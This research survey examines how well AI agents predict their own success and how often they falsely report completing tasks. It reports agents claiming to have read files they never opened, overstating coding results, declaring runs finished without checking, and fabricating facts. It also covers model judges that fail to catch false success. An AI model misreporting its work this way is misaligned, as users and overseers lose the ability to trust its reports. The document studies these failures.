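| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Every mean estimate in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. Using each model's success rate as the prediction for every task would have given Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The models' own best scores were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

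The errors also lean towards overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3. Automatically accepting patches with estimates of 0.7 or higher would have let most of the bad ones through.

For all three models, the estimate made before the attempt ranked successes above failures slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, even though the reviewer had seen more. The differences are between 0.02 and 0.09 and the intervals are about 0.25 wide, so 100 tasks are too few to show that the pattern is real. The results barely show that the models can rank better than chance, since only one of the seven intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report, the one for Claude's bug-finding review, lies wholly above 0.5.

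### Changing confidence during a run

Estimates made during the run fell steeply as the work went on:

| Model | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Because the early estimates were far too high, the fall brought the averages closer to the success rates, and by the last checkpoint Claude was underconfident by 10 points. But a fall in confidence did not predict which runs would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than in runs that failed (by 0.38). A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped successful and failing runs alike.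 Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64, but the size of its drop was not significantly related to the outcome.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to predict their own success while working on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems. Each agent was allowed 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it estimated its probability of finishing successfully with the calls it had left. Once an agent submitted a solution, they used its last estimate for all later steps, so the later figures cover the same tasks as the early ones instead of only the long runs.

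The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude configurations, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the agents got to know each task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less so. The researchers had expected estimates to improve. Four of the ten configurations, all OpenAI models, ranked outcomes significantly better after submitting than after the first call. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others, which also surprised the researchers.

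The Sonnet models at first got better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, but then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, then rose slowly on the failing ones too, which closed the gap between them. Several Sonnet models ranked outcomes much better again when asked to reflect on their finished solution, so a separate review may have some value that a running estimate lacks.

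Claude's confidence fell in one experiment and rose in the other. The experiments used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy of the model to judge a half-finished run and to consider signs of confusion, which encourages doubt, while Barkan and colleagues asked an agent partway through its own work whether it would succeed. In both, Claude's confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones less well late in the run than early on. In the web research tasks of Li and colleagues, mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through a run to 65% at the end, still far above the 31% of runs that succeeded.

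### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Of the methods Kaddour and colleagues tested for estimating success after an attempt, the bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration. In one example, the agent's patch failed to add an identifier correctly to the search feature of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible-looking addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. Bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

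The average can improve in two ways. The prompt may make the model lower every estimate by a similar amount, which helps whenever the estimates are too high but leaves their order much the same. Or it may make the model lower its estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, which adds information about which patches are bad. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished between the two by measuring how far estimates fell on successful and on failed attempts.

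| Model | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the two falls are practically the same, and its AUROC did not improve. The researchers then recalibrated GPT's ordinary reviews by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results. This reduced ECE to 0.01 without any extra reviewing, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Answering 35% every time would have done as well, so the low ECE doesn't show that GPT could tell success from failure. It does show that the bug-finding prompt gave GPT no benefit that recalibration couldn't provide.

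Rescaling cannot explain the results for Gemini and Claude, because their ranking improved. Both models lowered their estimates more on failures than on successes, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a larger sample would be needed to tell whether the prompt helped these two models find real faults.

Much newer reviewers have the same problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often ten models accepted wrong work by coding agents and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and 92% of the correct work, and this 15-point difference was the largest of the ten. GPT-6 Astra accepted far less of the wrong work (40%), but it also accepted only 42% of the correct work, so its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the work was correct.

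### Choosing whether to try

Barkan and colleagues first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its prediction. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

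They then turned the same tasks into contracts. A model could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. It saw nine contracts in a row, with its earlier decisions and results still in view. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, using 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and gave each contract a 50% chance of being solvable. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

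If a model succeeds with probability *p*, accepting earns it *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. At a stated probability of 0.8, the expected gain is 60 cents, so accepting is sensible. If the true probability is 0.5, accepting earns nothing on average. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness was overconfidence. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high.

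The argument for rationality has two steps. For each level of past profit, the researchers looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts when its estimate was above it and declined when it was below. Such thresholds matched nearly all of the decisions. They then worked out how the model must value money for these thresholds to make sense. At a threshold *t*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

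*t* × u(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × u(*w* − 1) = u(*w*)

where *w* is the profit so far and u is the value the model places on it. Suppose a model with no profit yet accepts only above 0.8. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4, and losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. All the models were risk averse in this way.

This is a fairly weak test of rationality. Any threshold between 0 and 1 produces a u that rises with profit, so the second step could hardly have failed. The researchers also fitted the thresholds to the decisions they were explaining. The models stated their estimate and their decision in the same reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree. The test does show that stated confidence is associated with a model's choices, so correcting the estimate might correct the choice.

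Some models earned more with experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing throughout. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to make money. Their estimates fell much less than their acceptance rates, and Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts accepted and the share of unsolvable ones accepted, so a model benefits from being able to rank contracts only once it declines the ones it rates lowest. The instructions asked for maximum profit, which strictly means accepting any contract with an estimated chance of success above 0.5. The cautious models required a higher estimate, which partly offset their overconfidence.

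### Anchoring, self-preference and other explanations

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges how good the patch looks instead of how hard the task is. In one task on the web browser qutebrowser, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix needed the exact name of a setting it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed. The bug-finding results fit this explanation for Claude and Gemini, whose ranking recovered to at least its level before the attempt, but not for GPT.

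Anchoring could explain why reviewers rank patches poorly, but it cannot explain most of the overconfidence, because the agents were already overconfident before any patch existed. Seeing the patch raised GPT's average estimate by about 3 points, but lowered Claude's by 3 and Gemini's by 22.

Another possibility is that models favour their own work. The researchers had GPT and Gemini each judge patches by both models on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. Both judges therefore rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, and GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks. A shared preference for the better coder explains these ratings at least as well as self-preference does. Both judges also greatly overestimated both sets of patches.

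In the contract experiment, the models had evidence that they could fail. The prompt warned that some tasks were very hard and that earlier failures were a sign of overconfidence, and the models saw the result of every contract they accepted. After eight contracts, all of them still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%.

An agent with private knowledge of its own work should predict the results better than an outsider. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested something close to this in October 2026. Six current models each read recent research papers, designed small experiments, and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold that the agent had set. A fresh copy of the same model made the same forecasts from only the paper and a short description of each experiment. The agents' Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.006 better than the fresh copies' scores, with an interval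 from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The average forecast of all six models as outside readers scored 0.179, against the agents' 0.192. The descriptions had to be complete enough for a separate agent to run the experiments, so the designer knew little that the reader didn't. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that having done the work makes an agent a better judge of it.

### Results on newer models

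The two coding studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. Studies of models released since mid-2026 use different tasks, so they can show whether overconfidence persists but not how much it has changed.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was extremely overconfident on hard mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's mean estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine of them, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

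The model's ratings were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70, so someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with those 17. Selecting problems that the model thought it could solve probably inflated the overconfidence, because such a list will contain many whose difficulty it has underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. The one conjecture it rated at 90% depended on inequalities that it could not prove. This resembles anchoring on a good-looking patch, except that the model anchored on a plan.

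*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison of agents' predictions before, during and after a task. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home, such as finding bread and eating it. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or undid its effect without an error message. Before, during and after each run, the agent listed the task requirements it expected to meet or believed it had met, and gave a probability that the list was exactly right.

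For all eight models, the list was more accurate after the run than before it, but agents still tended to credit themselves with more than they had done. ECE afterwards ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. Confidence distinguished right lists from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 before the run and 0.69 to 0.86 after it. AUROC was higher after the run for five models and lower for three, so these results do not support the hint from SWE-bench Pro that agents' confidence separates success from failure better when they have less information. The two sets of scores are not fully comparable, because an agent that correctly lists what it failed to do counts as right here, and that is easier to be confident about than whether a patch will pass hidden tests.

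The agents changed their forecasts between consecutive reports in only 12.5% of cases, and about nine in ten of the unchanged forecasts still predicted complete success. When agents did revise a forecast, accuracy rose by an average of 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. Agents also became more confident after steps they wrongly believed had helped, which is one way confidence could build up in a run that is making no progress.

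Models of the same generation can differ a good deal in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that look up answers to questions. For its most confident group of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in its own most confident group, and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

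### Underconfident agents

Some agents are underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that forecast world events. Asked in October 2025 whether New York's election for mayor would draw more than 1.3 million ballots, the agent multiplied the 1.1 million cast in the primary by the usual ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than two million people voted. In another case, the agent identified how the UN Security Council might pass a ceasefire resolution and cited the precedent, but gave a probability of only 8%. The council adopted a resolution in that way.

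FutureSearch suggests that training against overconfidence may have made the model avoid stating well-supported conclusions. But the examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and any forecaster's worst forecasts will include some that gave a low probability to events that then happened. The examples show that the agent sometimes departs from its own analysis, but not that it is underconfident on average.

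*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) covers all 104 matches of the tournament. For all four agents tested, the outcomes they favoured came true more often than they had predicted, with an ECE between 0.07 and 0.12. Favourites also did better than the bookmakers' odds implied, so unusual results at this tournament may explain some of the gap. The agents were also judging outside events, so they had no work of their own to overrate.

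Agents sometimes underestimate how well they have done, though less often than they overestimate it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents that had rebuilt a program from scratch to guess their score on hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. The newer Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low.

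Opus 5's apparent modesty seems to come from guesses that change too little with the quality of its work. Its average score was about 97%, and it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. On the hardest program, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed around 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. An agent that always predicts 75% is overconfident by 40 points where it succeeds 35% of the time and underconfident by 15 points where it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it is no better at judging its own success in one case than in the other.

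Kanke's results fit the same account, because the models that succeeded most often were the underconfident ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident about their experiments, which passed their thresholds about half the time. The other four models, three of them from OpenAI, were overconfident, and their experiments passed between 20% and 38% of the time.

*Blind Spots* (2026) measured how task difficulty affects overconfidence. Models estimated their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. Every model gave lower estimates on the harder set, but its success rate fell further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. Overconfidence varied more between models than between task sets. GLM-5.2, a large open model, was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

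Newer models may therefore be better calibrated partly because they succeed more often, which brings their success rates closer to their estimates, which were always high. That would also fit a 15-model reliability study, which found that calibration has improved more than discrimination. An operator who measures an agent's calibration on routine work and then gives it harder work should expect the overconfidence to return.

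## How often do agents report success on tasks they have failed?

It takes many runs to show that an agent's stated probabilities of success are wrong, but anyone who can read the payment records can check a statement such as "your refund has been processed" after a single run.

A wrong probability and a wrong report can also occur separately. An agent that would estimate a 40% chance of success if asked may still finish with "Done", while an overconfident agent may describe its work accurately. Users rarely see a probability, but they see the agent's closing message and often act on it. Four studies from June to November 2026 measured how far agents' claims of completion can be trusted. None collected probability estimates from the agents, so they don't show whether the agents that made false reports were also overconfident.

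### One set of false reports, several rates

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the final state of the system on two benchmarks. The larger, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani examined 9,876 published runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed, meaning the final state did not match what the task required.

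Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Words such as "successfully" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. By this rule, 616 of the failed runs (36%) were false successes, 753 (44%) were honest failures and the rest were ambiguous. Human readers agreed with the label in 91.5% of 200 cases. But the rule does not check whether the claimed action took place. An agent that correctly reports cancelling a booking but did not issue the refund can count as a false success.

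The other benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this reliance on wording because its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. They work in simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. The models tested were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out two of the four harnesses because their agents never wrote "fail". In the other two, agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status.

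That figure is a share of failures, which differs from the share of all runs and from the share of success reports that are false. The counts Advani published are detailed enough to work out all three:

| False successes as a share of | tau2-bench | AppWorld (two harnesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 36% | 76% of those that ended with a status |
| All runs | 6% | 41% |
| Reports of success | about 7% | 71% |

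The 7% assumes that every successful tau2-bench run ended with a claim of success. It is much lower than the 36% because the agents completed 82% of the tasks. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent's message needs the last row, while the first row is more useful for comparing how models behave when they fail. On tau2-bench, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The AppWorld share of failures excludes runs that stopped without writing a status. If those runs all failed, as seems likely, including them lowers the share from 76% to 49%.

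Developers' own figures can look far lower because they measure something else. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 0.25% of coding tasks by OpenAI staff. This is a share of all tasks, including those that went well, and it covers many kinds of serious misbehaviour, not just false reports. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low, although GPT-5.6 went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did.

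### Claims to have read unread files

An agent can misdescribe its work whether or not it succeeded at the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five long review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each job involved between 100 and 519 files, which fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) of every commercial model tested. The prompt asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

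Eight commercial models, working in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open models, working in Claude Code, completed 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model then sorted the reports from those runs, using a list of the files that the agent had not opened. By its count, the agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 reports, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The first two groups, which the researchers call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

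| Share of all runs | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. This was true, but it had opened only 136 of the modules, and compiling a file doesn't involve reading it. Claude Opus 5 was much more open in one of its proof reviews, describing 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

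Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and intricate partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. The same model can also score very differently on another test. Fable 5 falsely claimed full coverage 39% of the time in the file reviews, but its rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

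Six of the models did a further 1,200 runs in which subagents, extra copies of an agent that take on parts of a job, were either required or prohibited. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, out of 600 in each condition. But incomplete reviews became less likely to come with a warning, and the misleading share among them rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 30% of all reviews, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

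### Overstated results in everyday coding

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied logs that developers of public code repositories had voluntarily shared. They sampled 435 reports, one per session, and compared each report's claims with the record of the work up to that point. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not support it as strongly as the agent had stated it. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

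The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. The published precision and recall of the researchers' detector imply that it was about 21%, or 484 of the 2,356 claims with a clear label. Neither figure is a rate of failed tasks, since an agent can finish a task and still describe it inaccurately.

The researchers classified the errors in a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misreported an action, a number or a check, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% credited work or information to the wrong file, version or source. Some claims fit more than one category. This selection favours errors that users notice easily, such as a feature that still doesn't work, over those that are harder to notice, such as a wrong explanation of why it broke.

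In many of these cases the agent had done real work but claimed more than the work proved. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line stating that the checker had processed 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found any errors.

### A report that one check would have corrected

In another of these cases, an agent had to deliver a merge to an existing pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting acceptance. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to the code host without an error, and reported "Done".

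The pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed to a branch with a different name in the main repository, so the pull request had not changed. The passing tests were evidence about the merged code, and the successful push was evidence that some branch now contained that code, but the agent had no evidence about the pull request itself.

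The agent could have checked on the code host which commit (saved version of the code) the pull request pointed to, and compared it with the commit it had just made. The two would have differed, and the agent could then have accurately reported that the merge was ready and the tests passed, but that the pull request did not yet contain the merge.

This check would have corrected the agent's report but not finished the job, because the agent still had to find the right repository and push there. In the actual session, the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, and the agent tried another wrong destination before finding the right one. Yang and colleagues traced 286 such disputes, which took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

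### Finishing without checking

Researchers can test whether agents check the results of their actions by making the usual signs of success unreliable. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 tasks on seven custom websites, including a shop, an email service and a share-trading site. Agents attempted each task once on the normal site and once with a fault, and the researchers scored the final state of the server. The faults included decoy products, temporary errors and forged success responses, in which the server ignored a request but returned a normal-looking confirmation. A competent user could notice and recover from each fault.

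Six agents that read web pages as text averaged pass rates 22.9 percentage points lower on the faulty sites. Four of these agents, two built on Gemini models and two on GPT models, ended 99–100% of their runs on those sites by declaring the run finished. Depending on the model, 54–85% of the runs they declared finished had failed.

Those percentages are not strictly rates of false reporting, because an agent can declare a run finished without claiming success. If an agent declares nearly every run finished, the failure rate among those runs will be close to its overall failure rate, so the declaration gives almost no information about whether a run succeeded. The agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs finished. Of those runs, 55% and 58% had failed, compared with 68% and 72% of all faulty runs, so their declarations were slightly informative.

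Forged confirmations caused a large share of the failures. In 504 runs, agents received a forged confirmation, and they failed 70% of those runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the request, received the forged confirmation and declared the run finished at step five without checking the order's status. It passed the same task on the normal site.

The agents already had instructions to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so an instruction alone did not solve the problem. People could still complete many of the tasks after the researchers added the faults. On a subset of 140, their first-attempt pass rate fell from 76% to 66%.

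### Why model judges miss false success

Many developers use a second language model as a judge to check, from the record of a run, whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges on 295 runs from tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. None could reliably separate false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, and several results were at or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Giving the judges the expected actions and scoring criteria did not help much, and the best AUROC was then 0.63.

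Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs that ended with a claim of completion than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. In the most direct test, GPT-4o rewrote closing messages that admitted failure so that they claimed success, and left the rest of the run unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

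Confident wording therefore misleads judges, but it can't be the whole problem. Sonnet's AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message, and it was 0.61 when Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results. On AppWorld, where judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps, the best score was 0.54. One likely reason for these low scores is that a wrong action can look normal in the record. If the agent books the wrong flight, the booking system still returns a valid confirmation.

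Checking one claim at a time seems more promising. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra complete reports and the records behind them, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Their own method, FaithDetector, uses the same model but directs it to check for the types of error they had identified. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of those it flagged were unfaithful. In one report, it caught an agent claiming "infinite scroll" where the code used a "Load more" button.

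These results aren't directly comparable with Advani's, because the model is much newer and the question is different. A judge that compares a claim with a record already has the relevant evidence, but a judge of the whole task must also work out what the correct result would have been. The same research team labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share errors. Detectors can also work without a language model's judgement. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Advani's tests.

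### Training, checking and what the agent can see

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for appearing to complete tasks. If a grader reads an agent's final answer but cannot tell which files the agent opened, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims full coverage, so training discourages the admission. They also describe how the problem could arise without this penalty. If training tasks are so easy that agents always do the work they report, training never distinguishes doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference appears only later, when a task is long and making a false claim takes much less effort than doing the work.

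The most direct evidence that training rewards cause false reports comes from OpenAI, which attributed its earlier o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. The new training may have been too narrow, or the false reports may have another cause. None of the four studies varied the training reward and measured the effect on false reports, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

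Agents in the AppWorld results leaned strongly towards claiming success. All 454 agents that reported failure had failed, but 71% of the reports of success were wrong. This pattern could come from training that favours claims of completion, or from honest overconfidence, because an overconfident agent would report failure only when the evidence was overwhelming. The harness also affects what agents report. In the two harnesses that Advani left out, the same four models reported success 2,602 times and never reported failure.

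Failure to check the final state explains the browser results and the misdirected pull request well. It explains the file reviews poorly, because an agent that had opened one proof out of 240 could have learned this from its own tool calls alone.

In other tasks, the agent cannot observe whether it has succeeded. A customer-service agent can read the database, but it cannot see the state that the benchmark requires. If it misunderstands the airline's policy, the database will show that its wrong action went through. In the telecoms part of tau2-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see whether the problem has gone away. This may be why false successes made up only 3% of failures there, compared with 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop. But the comparison relies on a single domain with only 15 false successes, and telecoms tasks differ from the others in many ways.

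### Ignorance or misreporting

A false report comes from ignorance if nothing in the agent's context contradicted it. If something did, the agent has misreported, though it may have simply failed to use what it had read rather than intended to deceive.

The agent with the forged confirmation of a return did not know that its task had failed, but it could easily have checked. In another of Yin and colleagues' cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed two share orders that the site marked as "pending". It reported that it had sold all 92 shares, although no sale had gone through. That was misreporting, as was Sonnet 5's claim to have read 240 proofs. Reviews with subagents are harder to classify, because the main agent may know only what its subagents reported.

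The admissions that Yang and colleagues collected do not establish how much an agent knew when it wrote its report. In one case, an agent claimed to have fixed a set of missing database tables. It reread its code and found the fault only after the user tried the fix and objected. Smyth and colleagues chose not to question their agents afterwards, in case this revealed that the work was a test.

Researchers could avoid that problem by copying a run just before the closing message and questioning only the copy. They might ask the copy which files it had opened, or how likely it was that the task had succeeded. If the copy correctly listed the unopened files while the original claimed to have read everything, the agent had the correct information and did not report it. If the copy made the same false claim, the agent had lost track of what it had done.

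A second experiment would add the result of a state check to the agent's context before it writes its report. If most false reports then disappeared, the agents had mainly lacked information, and developers could fix much of the problem by building the check into the harness. If the false reports persisted, more checking would not help, and training would be the more likely cause.

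## Where do errors enter a run, and why do agents carry on past the evidence?

When an agent ends a run with a false report, the mistake behind it usually happened near the beginning. In between, the agent often reads results that contradict the mistake and carries on. Researchers have studied this interval by reading the full logs of failed runs, marking when each failure began and when it became visible, and restarting an agent from the middle of its own failed runs.

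### Ninety-five failed runs

The November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which opens with the Alex Turner run, covers 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents share the work. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed attempts at research questions by two such systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs agents to browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. CaptainAgent has a manager that assembles a team of agents with named areas of expertise.

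The annotation scheme uses 38 fields to describe one chain of events per run, starting at the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Other fields record the kind of fault, the later steps that reused the wrong information, any evidence against it, whether anything in the system flagged a problem, and how the agents responded. Every step named in a record must have a log reference that a reader can check.

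In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. The median distance from a fault to its visible result was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the system's picture of its task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information and still made a bad decision. Fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it hadn't established or claimed a check it hadn't made, account for 26%, and misread or dropped results for 11%. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents never saw the real question.

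In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of these it was there when the error entered. In 60 of the 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One verifying agent noted that a set of distances was "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

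An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four of these responses removed any of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. The annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule that a restored agent would have followed again.

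Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so it is less striking that every response failed. If an agent had noticed an error and fully removed it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. For the same reason, 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general.

The annotator was also a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and no person checked its judgements against their own reading of the runs. It was told to record the *earliest* fault, which biases the recorded starting point towards the beginning of the run. Both Who&When systems ran on GPT-4o, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), so newer models may behave differently. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results concern wrong answers more than damage.

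### The delay between error and symptom

A larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), also found that errors start early. It examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people read each of the 1,184 failed runs and decided the final labels.

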